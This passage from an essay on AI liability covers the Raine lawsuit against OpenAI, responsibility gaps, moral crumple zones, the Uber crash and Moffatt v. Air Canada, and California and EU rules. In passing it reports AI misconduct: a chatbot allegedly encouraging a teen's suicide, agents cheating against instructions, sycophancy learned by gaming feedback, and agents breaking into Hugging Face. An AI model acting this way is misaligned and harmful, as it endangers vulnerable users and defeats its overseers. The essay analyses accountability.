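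Almost everyone in this dispute, on both sides, has something to gain, but that alone doesn't make them wrong. Axios reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya suspected others would use Patel's essay in a campaign to shut down openly published models. Johnson and Verdicchio want to change how people talk about AI partly because they worry that public fear may impede AI research. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

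### When the user takes the blame

Calling AI a tool can also move blame from the maker to the user. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court over the death of their son Adam. He killed himself that April at 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him and discouraged him from turning to his family, and that OpenAI designed it to make users dependent. In October they amended the complaint to allege that the company had deliberately weakened its safeguards for conversations about suicide.

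OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied causing Adam's death. To the extent that anything could count as a cause, it blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". It cited its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have parental consent and prohibited bypassing its safety measures. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had thought about suicide long before he used it.

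Lawyers list every defence they can in such a document, so it shows what OpenAI hoped to prove, not what happened. Some of it may be right. If ChatGPT did urge Adam more than 100 times to get help, that is relevant to how far the company was at fault, but so is whatever else the chatbot told him.

OpenAI's defence has the same form as the narrow claim that a tool's dangers lie in what its operator does with it. The word "unforeseeable" is particularly hard to accept, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to respond to users who talked about suicide and so had foreseen that some would. On the day the Raines sued, the company also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which is a fault in the product whatever the user does. Schlienger, who counts designers and developers among the people whose thinking goes on in a machine, would have no reason to accept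 the defence.

Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025, four over suicides and the others over delusions and similar harm. If courts accepted misuse as a complete defence in such cases, companies would have less reason to make their products safe for unwell people, who are the least able to follow terms of use.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

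The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody is to blame for harm caused by a machine that learns. We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they can foresee what it will do and have some control over it, but the maker and owner of a learning machine may not have enough foresight or control. Johnson and Verdicchio quote his example of AIBO, a robot dog, which might learn to save its battery by galloping and then run into and injure a small child. Matthias thinks nobody could justly be held responsible for this injury, and calls such cases a *responsibility gap*.

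Johnson and Verdicchio answer that designers who gave the robot dog the goal of saving power and the ability to gallop should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. They add that releasing a robot that can hurt people is itself a human act. This argument works for the robot dog, since anyone could foresee that a galloping machine would collide with things. It is less convincing when a careful designer wouldn't have known which goal was missing. Developers who train AI agents try to supply the missing goals, but agents still cheat after being told not to.

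Matthias's gap is most plausible for blame, which usually depends on what a person knew and could have done. It is much less plausible for compensation, because a company can foresee that a learning machine will sometimes cause harm, even if it can't foresee which harm, and can set aside money or buy insurance. Criminal law is closer to blame. The main American computer crime statute, for example, is aimed chiefly at people who *intentionally* get into computers without permission. If nobody at OpenAI intended that, "GPT's first felony" may have been a felony of which no person was guilty.

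In *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* (2026), Rani and Williams of the International Labour Organization attribute what they call the accountability gap to the difficulty of understanding AI systems, which even the companies that design them can't fully explain. They also call AI's autonomy a "convenient fiction" because it hides the people who label training data and rank models' answers. In surveys from 2022 and 2023, such workers in Kenya earned about $1.10 an hour. Some content moderators have to handle one item every 50 seconds. The claims about unexplained behavior and hidden labor are compatible, because a system can depend on thousands of people and still do things that none of them can explain.

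Rani and Williams also describe how low pay and pressure to work fast lead to errors in the data, which can cause a wrong medical diagnosis much later. It would be easy to blame the worker who chose the wrong label. Blaming the worker would be the reverse of Matthias's gap, and the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this kind of error to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the nearest human in an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology, even if that person had little control over it.

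One of her cases is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her. American investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off while the computer was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was sentenced to three years' probation.

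Vasquez was partly to blame, because she had been looking at her phone, and the investigators named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. But they also criticised Uber for failing to supervise its drivers properly and guard against complacency. People are bad at monitoring a machine that nearly always works, and Uber had chosen to rely on them to do it.

AI agents could put many more people in that position. Tech Policy Press' *When AI agents fail, people ask the wrong question about why* argues that the further a person's decision is from what an agent eventually does, the harder it is to say they authorised it. A rule requiring someone to oversee the agent may guarantee only that somebody was watching, perhaps the wrong thing. An officer who approves targets faster than anyone could check them would be in a similar position.

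Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends that developers and employers share the burden instead of leaving it to individual users. Developers would make it easier to trace a result to the work that produced it and to constrain an agent before it starts. Employers would give the people who check the agent's work enough time and authority to act on what they find. These changes would make it fairer to blame a user who ignored a clear warning.

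### How courts and legislators assign liability

None of this requires a court to decide whether AI is a tool or an agent. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site said the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay him the difference.

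In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case on 14 February 2024, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also rejected the suggestion that Moffatt should have checked another page, since Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

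The decision concerns a small sum and doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is easy to apply to other cases. Rivers asked only whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The answer would have been the same for a printed leaflet and, as far as anyone can tell, for a chatbot that could think.

Legislators have since written rules that work in a similar way:

| Rule | Starting date | Who may have to answer |
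|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | 2 February 2025 | Whoever sells, puts into service or uses the system |
| California's AB 316 | 1 January 2026 | Whoever developed, modified or used the AI |
| EU Product Liability Directive | For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | The manufacturer and, in some cases, importers and others |

AB 316 bars the excuse that worries Schlienger. In a lawsuit over harm by AI, a defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The statute defines artificial intelligence as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", so a court can accept that a system acted without instructions and still hold its developer liable.

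California's statute stops a company from excusing itself by calling its AI an agent, but it leaves other defences open, including evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and how far another person was at fault. A company can still argue that nobody could have predicted what its agent did, which is much the same as Matthias's argument. It can also still blame the user, as OpenAI did in the Raine case, a defence that treats AI as a tool.

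The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, and according to its preamble, the ban applies even if the company did not intend the harm. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person". The distortion must impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

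The word "purposefully" does not necessarily exempt a chatbot that becomes manipulative by accident. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 include systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or by gaming human feedback, even if their provider didn't intend it. Sycophancy can arise this way. Ordinary flattery would probably not be covered, because the harm has to be significant, but a chatbot that drew someone deeper into a delusion might be.

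The new Product Liability Directive replaces European rules from 1985 and counts software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider how its ability to keep learning after its sale may affect it. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. This is almost a direct answer to Matthias, since the maker of his robot dog would have to pay even though nobody had foreseen the galloping.

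Two exceptions still allow companies to make some of the old arguments. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, unless national law removes this defence. Courts can also reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. Companies will probably rely on both, and claimants will answer the first by citing the growing number of published tests in which AI systems depart from their instructions.

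Hugging Face could not have used the directive even if the attack had happened later. Only natural persons can claim under it, and most of the agents that broke in were running a model that OpenAI had never put on the market.
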